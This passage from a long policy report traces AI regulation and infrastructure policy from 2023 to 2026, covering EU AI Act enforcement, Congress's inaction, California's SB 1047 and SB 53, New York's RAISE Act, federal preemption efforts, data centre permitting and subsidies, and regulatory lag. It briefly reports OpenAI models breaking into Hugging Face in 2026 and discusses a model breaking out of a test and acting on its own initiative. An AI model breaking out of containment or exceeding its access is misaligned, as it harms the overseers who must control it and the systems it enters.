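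Four members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the Act, are less sure and complained that current rules did not apply to research, testing or development. Benifei still thinks the AI Office has strong powers over models on the EU market, including the power to order a recall. But those powers may come too late to matter. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can tell a regulator it has shut down the model in question and now uses another.

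### Slow procedure or a moving target

The Act was slow, but legislators moved fairly quickly by EU standards. ChatGPT had been public for 44 months before the Commission could enforce any of the Act's duties on OpenAI. The GDPR, however, took more than six years from proposal to application, a year longer than the AI Act took from proposal to enforcement of its rules on AI models.

Leicht's July 2025 essay *A Moving Target* argues instead that the Act's drafters repeatedly wrote rules for the technology of the day, which soon changed. They first regulated finished systems, and then powerful general-purpose models arrived. They added a threshold for training compute, and then developers began to make models more capable by letting them reason for longer while answering. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, six weeks after the Act entered into force.

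The threshold soon looked less reliable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, training R1's base model took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. The Act therefore did not presume that R1 posed systemic risk, although it did presume this of GPT-4, which scored lower on those tests.

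Leicht's argument applies less well to the rest of the Act. Officials count all the compute that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, so the threshold captures some of the shift to post-training. It misses the compute a model uses while answering, but the Commission can individually designate models that rely on it. The duties are also fairly general, since a developer can test for dangerous abilities and report a break-in whether the model gained those abilities from pre-training or from longer reasoning.

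When enforcement began, Virkkunen said that "Europe anticipated this development", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. But the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, acknowledged that legislators adopting the Act could not have imagined what AI can do now.

Acting faster would not have solved this problem. If the EU had passed the Commission's proposal within eighteen months, it would have had a law before ChatGPT, but that law would have imposed no duties on the developers of such models. The long negotiations gave Parliament time to add the duties the Commission now relies on.

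The delay after December 2023 is harder to defend. Negotiators had by then agreed on the duties and the threshold, and there was no technological reason to delay enforcement until August 2026. They chose a transition period so that companies could prepare and the Commission could build an office. Gabriele Mazzini, a Commission official who helped write the Act and resigned in 2024, complained that the aim had been to pass the law and think about implementation later. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

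## Late 2023 to 2025: Congress studies AI and the states legislate

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American companies. Yet Congress spent much of 2023 and 2024 studying AI, and by the end of 2025, two years after the EU agreed on duties for general-purpose models, it had passed no law on frontier models. California and New York wrote their own rules, and in 2025 Republicans in Congress and the White House tried to stop the states from regulating AI.

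### The Senate's forums and roadmap

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, formed a working group in 2023 with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. AI did not belong to any single Senate committee, so they decided to educate the whole chamber first. They organised three briefings that summer, the last of them classified, and nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. Reporters and the public could not attend the forums.

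More than 150 outside experts took part in the forums. The first included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, along with civil rights leaders and the heads of the main trade union federation and a teachers' union. Later forums covered jobs, elections, privacy, copyright, AI risks and national security. Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap* that more than 70 of the 100 senators had attended at least one forum.

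The group published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, 2024) on 15 May 2024. The four senators were most specific about money. They wanted Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI innovation as soon as possible, the target that the National Security Commission on AI had set in 2021. They called for an emergency spending bill to close the gap between existing spending and that target.

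On regulation, the senators mostly asked others to consider what to do. They encouraged companies to test their systems and withhold any that fell short of industry standards. They asked Senate committees to "consider" rules based on what a model can do, and to work out when the government should require testing before release. Experts at the forums had disagreed over whether to sort models by training compute, size or use. The senators preferred to sort them by capability, with stand-in measures where tests were not yet good enough. They also asked committees to decide when a model would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does nuclear weapons data.

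The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* described the roadmap as light on specific regulations. IBM's chief executive praised it, but *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) found that most reactions were negative.

Schumer had warned that "the longer we wait, the bigger the gap becomes". But he also called innovation the Senate's "north star" and left the drafting to the committees, hoping to pass some bills by the end of the year. On the day of his speech, one committee was considering three bills on AI in elections, none of which became law.

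### What Congress passed

The House of Representatives set up its own task force in February 2024, with 12 members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, who had introduced the resolution written by ChatGPT, was co-chair. Their report of 17 December made 89 recommendations. The task force favoured an incremental approach in which existing agencies regulated AI in their own sectors, and found little evidence for restricting models with openly published weights. NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* pointed out that only a few legislative days remained that year. Any bill not passed by early January would lapse with the old Congress.

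Members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of those laws were provisions in defence or spending bills. The research service judged that the most expansive was arguably the National AI Initiative Act, which created a White House office and some committees. Many of the unsuccessful bills would have relied on voluntary guidelines or on companies reporting the results of their own tests.

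The best-known AI law of 2025 was the Take It Down Act, which the House passed by 409 votes to 2 and President Trump signed on 19 May. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since May 2026 online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Unlike the EU's later ban on AI systems that make such images, the act places no duty on the developers of the models.

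The filibuster and rivalry between committees made any AI bill harder to pass. But the leaders of both chambers never put a bill on frontier models to a vote, so procedure was not the only obstacle. In 2023 and 2024 they did not choose among the approaches their experts proposed. After January 2025 Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, and most of their leaders wanted fewer rules for AI companies.

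### The models and duties in SB 1047

California came closest to regulating frontier models in 2024. By its governor's count, it was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes Wiener's reason for not waiting: "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen".

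The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing would have cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models that another company made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar thresholds, except for inflation adjustments.

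An early version, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would also have covered models trained with less compute if developers could reasonably expect them to perform as well. Wiener later dropped this provision and added the cost condition, which protected smaller companies but could have made the law too narrow. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run at the compute threshold would cost about $70 million, so a model just above the threshold might have been exempt. Falling chip prices would have exempted more models each year.

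The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered similar disasters caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would have been a serious crime. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

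Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The plan would have had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms and under what conditions it would shut the model down. The developer would also have had to follow the plan and publish a version without trade secrets.

Before release, the developer had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Executives had to sign annual statements on compliance, and the company had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Cloud companies had to identify customers who rented enough computing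 power to train a covered model.

Some of these duties would have applied while a model was still inside the company, a situation the EU found difficult to handle in 2026. The shutdown duty covered training, and reportable incidents included a model acting on its own initiative in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. A developer whose model broke out of a test could therefore have been required to tell the attorney general within three days, even if it had never offered the model to the public.

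The attorney general could seek a court order over any violation, but developers faced fines only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, that meant up to $10 million and $30 million. These fines would have been small compared with the harm from a disaster, but the attorney general could also sue for damages.

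### Support, opposition and the votes

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the Center for AI Safety and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

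OpenAI argued that rules on national security risks should come from the federal government. Investors and academics worried more about open models, because legal responsibility for misuse of copies a company can't control might discourage it from publishing a model's weights. Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. He also cut back the attorney general's power to seek fines before any harm occurred, and replaced a proposed new regulator with a nine-member board inside an existing agency.

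The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee concluded that the bill's requirements were "not onerous" because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation. The committee's argument is convincing against the complaint that the bill would directly burden start-ups. It is less convincing for start-ups that build their products on a large company's open model, because they would lose out if that company stopped publishing its weights.

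The bill passed both houses easily. The state Senate approved it in May by 32 votes to 1, according to the website California Compute. On 28 August 48 of the Assembly's 80 members voted for it, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and the Senate accepted the amended version the next day. The governor, Gavin Newsom, then had to decide whether to veto it.

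### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and training compute. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored where a company used its model, so it would apply strict standards to a large model even when it performed basic functions, but none to a smaller model making critical decisions.

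The two objections would lead to different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a legislature should cover more models or require all models to be tested for dangerous abilities. If the danger depends on where people use AI, the legislature should regulate particular uses, as the EU's 2021 proposal did, but its law would have the same gap for general-purpose models.

Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and he pointed to work at the US AI Safety Institute and in his own administration. He had also signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. Newsom faced the evidence dilemma too, and he chose to wait. Four months later Trump revoked the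 executive order behind much of the federal work.

Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), a statement from one of the bill's sponsors, said the veto lost the country its most promising opportunity for AI guardrails. Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that advocates had asked for restrictions too early, when companies could already see the costs but voters could not yet see any benefit. He thought their campaign had left an organised opposition that would be more effective next time. He would have put the effort into building bodies like the AI safety institutes, which attract fewer opponents and could support stronger rules later.

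California passed a frontier AI law one year after the veto, so the opposition was less lasting than Leicht feared. But the law was much weaker than what Wiener had first proposed.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that outside experts would help the state develop safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The group's leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In June 2025 they recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and report incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener used these ideas in a new bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

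New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it to be closer to California's law. The legislature passed the amendments in 2026, and the table shows the amended version.

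| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | All developers of covered models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes, before training | Yes | Yes |
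| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, mainly for staff working on safety | No |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Yes | No | No |
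| Maximum fine | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 2025, with fines from 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Both states dropped the clauses that would have let a court block the release of a model for being too dangerous. A company covered by SB 53 decides for itself which risks it will accept and how to test for them. It publishes those decisions in a safety framework, and before releasing a new model it publishes a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

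The attorney general can fine a company that does not follow its own framework or makes misleading claims about catastrophic risk. SB 53 turned the Seoul promise to publish a framework into a legal duty for the largest developers, although a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. The fines are also low. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, while the EU can fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue.

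SB 53 also kept the 10^26 threshold, the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticised first. It added a revenue test, which makes a small company with a dangerous model even less likely to face the main duties. His objection to the threshold therefore can't have been decisive. He probably found a crude threshold easier to accept in a disclosure law, since a company wrongly included would have to publish some documents but could still release its model. Like the EU's rules, SB 53 counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the compute a model uses to answer queries.

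New York required faster incident reports than California did and set up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. In 2026, Illinois's SB 315 brought back the audits that California and New York had left out.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, before either governor had signed a frontier law, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill, which the House passed by a single vote. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money to give states a financial reason to accept it. He then negotiated a five-year version with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn, but she withdrew her support.

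On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Leicht describes opposition ranging from the Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene to the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, but he thinks the fight was much closer than the vote implies. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once he knew he had lost. Jackson (2025), in *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence*, joked that a survey of the 99 senators might find 99 different reasons. Some wanted to protect children or musicians, and others objected to Washington overriding the states. The vote shows that senators did not want to ban state laws without a federal replacement, but it does not show that a majority supported regulating frontier models.

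Leicht also opposed the moratorium, because governments might need to act on AI at short notice. But he did not think anyone knew enough to write comprehensive rules, and he argued that SB 1047's thresholds would already have been a poor way to identify the leading models. The bill's annual updates would have reduced this problem from 2027. He supported transparency requirements and whistleblower protections much like those California adopted three months later, but warned that politicians have little reason to champion such modest measures when advocates describe the danger as enormous.

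### Executive Order 14365

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to add preemption to the annual defence bill and failed. On 11 December Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states were regulating business outside their borders. He cited Colorado's 2024 ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of an excessive law, arguing that it might force models to give false answers.

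A president can't repeal a state law, so the order directs federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and was to withhold some remaining broadband money from the states that had them.
- Other agencies had to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws.
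- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

The Commerce Department's list had to include any law that might violate free speech or other constitutional protections by forcing developers to disclose information. This could threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mostly require disclosure. The claim that states are regulating beyond their borders may be harder to win in court, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mainly affected farmers in other states.

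Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, so the threat did not stop New York.

### One national rule, or none

Supporters of a single national rule have a reasonable case. A company trains one model and offers it across the country, so a strict law in California affects people in Texas who did not elect California's legislators. Complying with fifty definitions of a safety incident would cost money without making anyone safer. The federal government also has the intelligence agencies and weapons scientists needed to judge the most serious risks. Even the companies that supported state laws generally preferred a federal one.

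The cost argument is weaker for frontier AI laws than for AI laws in general. A start-up selling hiring software might have to study Colorado's rules and those of several other states. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose their main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the two laws are now very similar. California can also accept an incident report filed under an equivalent federal rule.

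The stronger objection is that a moratorium would have removed the states' rules before Congress had replaced them. Congress usually overrides state laws when it sets a national standard, as it has done for car safety, but in 2025 there was no federal standard for frontier models. A moratorium would have left only general laws, such as those on fraud and product liability, and the companies' own promises. If Congress had then moved as slowly as it had since 2023, the gap would have lasted for years, and companies free of state regulation would have had less reason to ask for a federal law.

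Trump accepted that a national framework should come from Congress and told his advisers to draft one. He asked them to leave in place state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI, but did not exempt state laws on catastrophic risk. His order also called for the framework to protect children, copyright and communities, and to prevent censorship, but it did not ask for the framework to require testing of frontier models before release.

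## 2025: permits, power supply and subsidies

Governments moved quickly in 2025 to help AI companies build data centres, the buildings that house AI chips. By mid-February the United States, Britain, France and the European Commission had all announced plans for them. In July President Trump ordered faster federal permits for data centres. Companies and investors were to supply most of the money announced, while governments mainly offered land, permits, tax relief and political backing.

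### Electricity and grid connections

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip by 2025, draws up to 700 watts. A hundred thousand of them need 70 megawatts, and the surrounding equipment and cooling can roughly double that, to more electricity than 100,000 American homes use. The ten thousand older chips in Heim and Koessler's example would need only about 4 megawatts before cooling.

A company can build a data centre in a year or two, but it may wait longer for a grid connection. The grid operator first has to check whether its power lines can carry the extra load, and building new lines can take many years. Some developers install their own gas turbines instead, which usually require an air pollution permit.

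In the United States, counties and towns decide what companies may build on most private land, while state regulators and utilities handle most grid connections. Federal agencies are involved mainly when a project needs federal land, funding or permits. Planning and electricity law therefore affected how fast companies could add training compute, although neither was written with AI models in mind.

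### Federal land in exchange for testing

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January, six days before he left office. He gave the Defense and Energy departments until 28 February to find, if possible, at least three sites each to lease out for frontier AI data centres. They were to choose the winning companies by 30 June. The target was to start construction by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

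The leases were to require companies to:

- obtain enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour
- pay all the costs, including market rent and any new transmission lines
- meet security standards for protecting model weights
- sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute to help it evaluate models developed or run on the site

The two departments could drop a condition if they thought it conflicted with national defence or the public interest. The leases would also have bound only companies that wanted federal land. Even so, Biden had found a way to require testing in return for public support without a new law from Congress.

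Trump revoked the order on 23 July, after 190 days. He kept the idea of using federal land, and the Energy Department chose four sites that month, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. But his replacement order did not require companies to buy clean power or let the government test their models.

### Stargate and the AI Action Plan

On 21 January, his first full day back in office, Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The new company planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, beginning with $100 billion. Its first investors were those three companies and MGX, a fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. The US government contributed no money, but Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help the company get electricity. Elon Musk claimed the investors did not have the money. Construction at the first site,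 in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024, so at least part of the project did not depend on Trump's support.

Two days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Besides ordering the review of Biden's AI measures, Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The order did not shorten any permitting process or provide any money.

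On 23 July the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which proposed more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Many were meant to promote AI, such as removing regulations that hindered it and expanding the electricity grid. But the AI Action Plan also recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed safety institute, evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It proposed research into how models work and how people can control them, stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, and secure data centres for military and intelligence use.

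The plan therefore treated some frontier risks as serious, but it did not require developers to submit their models for testing. Agencies could carry out some of the proposals themselves, but other proposals needed new rules, money or the companies' cooperation.

### What the July permitting order changed

On the day of the action plan, Trump also signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. Projects that supply them, such as transmission lines, gas pipelines and chip factories, qualify if they cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 megawatts of demand. Cabinet secretaries can also designate smaller ones.

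Several of the changes concern the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major decision before they make it. Agencies can skip the full study for categorical exclusions, which are types of decision that normally have little environmental effect.

| Review | What Trump ordered | Projects that could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental study under NEPA | Agencies list existing exclusions within 10 days and work on new ones | Projects that need a federal decision |
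| NEPA review of federal loans and grants | Agencies presume they lack enough control to require a study if they pay less than half the cost | Projects with federal financial support |
| Protection of endangered species | Agencies consult once on common construction work for the next ten years | Projects on federal sites chosen for data centres |
| Permits affecting wetlands and waterways | The Army considers a single nationwide permit for this kind of work | Projects that disturb federally protected waters |
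| Coordination between agencies | A federal council can publish a timetable and track progress | Projects that agencies refer to the council |

The Environmental Protection Agency also had to revise air, water and toxic-substance rules that affected these projects, and identify polluted sites where companies could build. The Commerce Department had to start an initiative to support projects through loans, grants, tax incentives or agreements to buy their output, but Trump did not say how much the department should spend.

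The effect of Trump's order on a data centre depended on the centre's location and financing. A company building on private land with its own money might never have needed a NEPA study, so the new exclusions would save it no time. It could still benefit if agencies approved a gas pipeline to the site sooner. But the order could not shorten a county's planning process or a state utility's study of whether the grid could supply the building.

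### The Genesis Mission

In November Trump ordered the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into a single platform (Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025). Researchers would use it to train scientific models and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department's stated aim was to double the productivity and impact of American research (*Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation*, Department of Energy, 2025).

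Trump compared the project with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. The order requires cybersecurity measures and careful vetting of outside users. It names no budget and makes the demonstration "subject to available appropriations" from Congress.

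### Private pledges and recycled money in Europe

The British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025. Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Sunak, wrote the plan, and ministers accepted nearly all of his 50 recommendations. They promised to increase public computing power for AI research twentyfold by 2030. They also created AI Growth Zones, where data centre developers would get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. The first was at Culham in Oxfordshire, on land belonging to the UK's nuclear fusion agency. In November ministers announced cheaper electricity from 2027 for data centres in some of the zones in Scotland and northern England.

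At the Paris summit in February, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, which was meant to raise €200 billion. It included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In its AI Continent Action Plan in April, the Commission set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and promised a law to make data centres easier to build.

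| Announcement | Headline sum | Where the money was to come from |
|---|---|---|
| UK action plan | £14 billion | Three technology companies |
| Stargate | $500 billion | Companies and investors, including an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund |
| President Macron's announcement in France | €109 billion | Mostly companies and foreign investors, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates |
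| InvestAI | €200 billion | €150 billion from companies and investors, €50 billion from public sources |

These figures are not comparable with annual government budgets because they cover different periods and investors can delay or abandon a project. The Commission planned to take its initial contribution to InvestAI from existing EU programmes, so not all of the public share was new money.

Adding up government announcements can count the same project twice. In 2023 Sunak's government promised about £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. Labour cancelled it in August 2024, complaining that the Conservatives had not set aside the money. In June 2025 Labour promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer at the same university.

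### Tax relief and the cost of testing

American states were already subsidising data centres before ChatGPT. Virginia, which has more of them than any other state, exempts qualifying companies from sales tax on servers and other equipment. A company generally has to invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. The state legislature's audit commission estimated that the exemption cost $928 million in the 2023 financial year. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so companies claim the exemption again when they replace them.

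Congress added tax relief in July 2025, in the same bill from which the Senate had removed the moratorium on state AI laws. The bill let companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the first year instead of spreading it over several. It also raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent.

Governments spent far less on testing models. In its 2024 spending law, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, about a ninetieth of Virginia's annual tax relief. The British institute says its funding is £66 million a year, less than a tenth of the sum promised for the Edinburgh supercomputer.

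Neither comparison is like for like. Virginia's tax relief covers all kinds of data centres, including those that store photographs or bank records. Some of the companies would have built elsewhere without it, so the state could not have collected the whole $928 million. The American testing figure leaves out work by the Energy Department and intelligence agencies. The cost of the Edinburgh supercomputer will be spread over several years. The British institute can use public supercomputers for its tests, so some of the money for building them also supports oversight.

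Testing also costs less, since it requires researchers and computing time but no power stations. Even a generous testing budget would be small compared with the cost of a large data centre. The imbalance in spending is therefore weaker evidence of governments' priorities than Trump's decision to keep offering federal land while dropping the testing agreements.

### Texas pauses grid connections

In 2026 the strongest resistance to this policy came from states and towns. On 3 August Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas and a Republican like Trump, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). In response, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, paused its first group study of large electricity users the same day and stopped approving connections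 for data centres of 75 megawatts or more.

ERCOT faced an estimated 474 gigawatts of interconnection requests, according to Walton's *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (2026). That was more than five times the Texas grid's record demand of a little over 90 gigawatts. Many of the requests were speculative, and the chair of the state's utility commission had predicted in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it conditionally placed 66.4 gigawatts in its top category and excluded 302.2 gigawatts from the study, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

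ERCOT had a practical reason to check the queue, because building power lines for data centres that never opened would waste money. But Abbott also faced protests over electricity, water use and pollution. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres as well.

The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, even though ERCOT had not finished its audit. The National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that the pause on grid connections had ended. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat. She had promised to keep data centre approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

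### Local votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Citizens had proposed more than half of the measures, and 77 percent of voters rejected data centre development overall, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

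Some reports exaggerated the results. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) suggests statewide bans, but the votes were in individual communities. Mother Jones describes the successful measures as bans or halts to all planned facilities, but The National Law Review points out that many were narrower. Some applied only to data centres above 25 megawatts, and some lasted only 180 days. State law could also protect projects that already had approval. One measure in Kansas was much stricter, placing a ten-year ban on data centres that used more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

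Voters' main concerns included energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI development, as Betz (2026) reported in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. The measures covered data centers, not the models inside them. A 25-megawatt limit could stop a company from building a large training cluster in one town, but the company could train the same model elsewhere without testing it any differently.

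### The permitting bill

Congress continued to support faster construction after the election. On 19 November the Senate voted 62 to 33 for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which shortens federal reviews of power plants, transmission lines and other energy projects. Fifteen Democrats voted for it, including Chuck Schumer, according to KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). The House passed it on 1 December by 249 votes to 176 and sent it to Trump, who had urged Congress to approve it.

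The bill goes further than Trump's 2025 order because Congress can change the environmental laws themselves. Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* summarises the main changes. In most cases, agencies would have 120 days after finishing a review to decide on a project. Opponents would have 150 days to bring certain lawsuits, and agencies would find it harder to withdraw issued permits.

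Congress also responded to anger over electricity prices. The bill requires federal energy regulators to revise transmission charges so that data centres pay for their share of the grid and for the extra costs they cause. In January 2025, Biden had set a similar condition for companies leasing federal land. The bill's main provisions do not include his condition on testing models.

Environmental groups objected that the bill would encourage more gas power plants for data centres and make energy projects harder to challenge in court. Oregon's two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, wanted to amend the bill to ban data centres on public land, but the Republican majority blocked Merkley's attempt to guarantee votes on his amendments.

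## How long the lag was, and whether it was too long

China had binding rules on generative AI eight and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took 32 months, and Britain still had no law on frontier models after almost four years. These figures depend heavily on which model and which rule are chosen as the start and end points. They also don't show whether a government waited too long, because that depends on what it could have known and done earlier.

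### From a new capability to a binding rule

The most direct attempt to measure the lag is in the forum post that counted AI regulatory events before and after ChatGPT. It takes six milestones in language models, self-driving vehicles and protein prediction, and looks for three dates in China, the EU, the UK and the US: the announcement of the capability, the first official document that addressed it, and the first binding rule in force. The recognition lag runs from the announcement to the document, and the response lag from the document to the rule.

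The author calculates a median wait from announcement to rule of 10.2 months for China and between 32.1 and 62.2 months for the EU. The US and the UK have no median because, when the data ended on 31 December 2025, most of their rules were still pending or had been replaced by voluntary commitments. Self-driving vehicles got rules fairly quickly, after nine and a half months in China and two years in the US. No jurisdiction had a binding rule aimed at the biological risks of programs like AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins.

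The author concludes that officials often notice a new capability quickly and that most of the lag comes from turning this attention into law. In the EU the recognition lag was negative, since the Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released. That reading is generous because the proposal did not cover general-purpose models. But Slovenia's November 2021 draft discussed them a year before ChatGPT, so the conclusion holds for the EU on a stricter reading too.

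The numbers are rough. The author again coded the dates by hand, and nobody peer-reviewed the work. The post also contains a second median for China, 31 months, from an analysis that apparently merged some of the milestones. With only six milestones, adding or combining one can easily move the median by a year or more.

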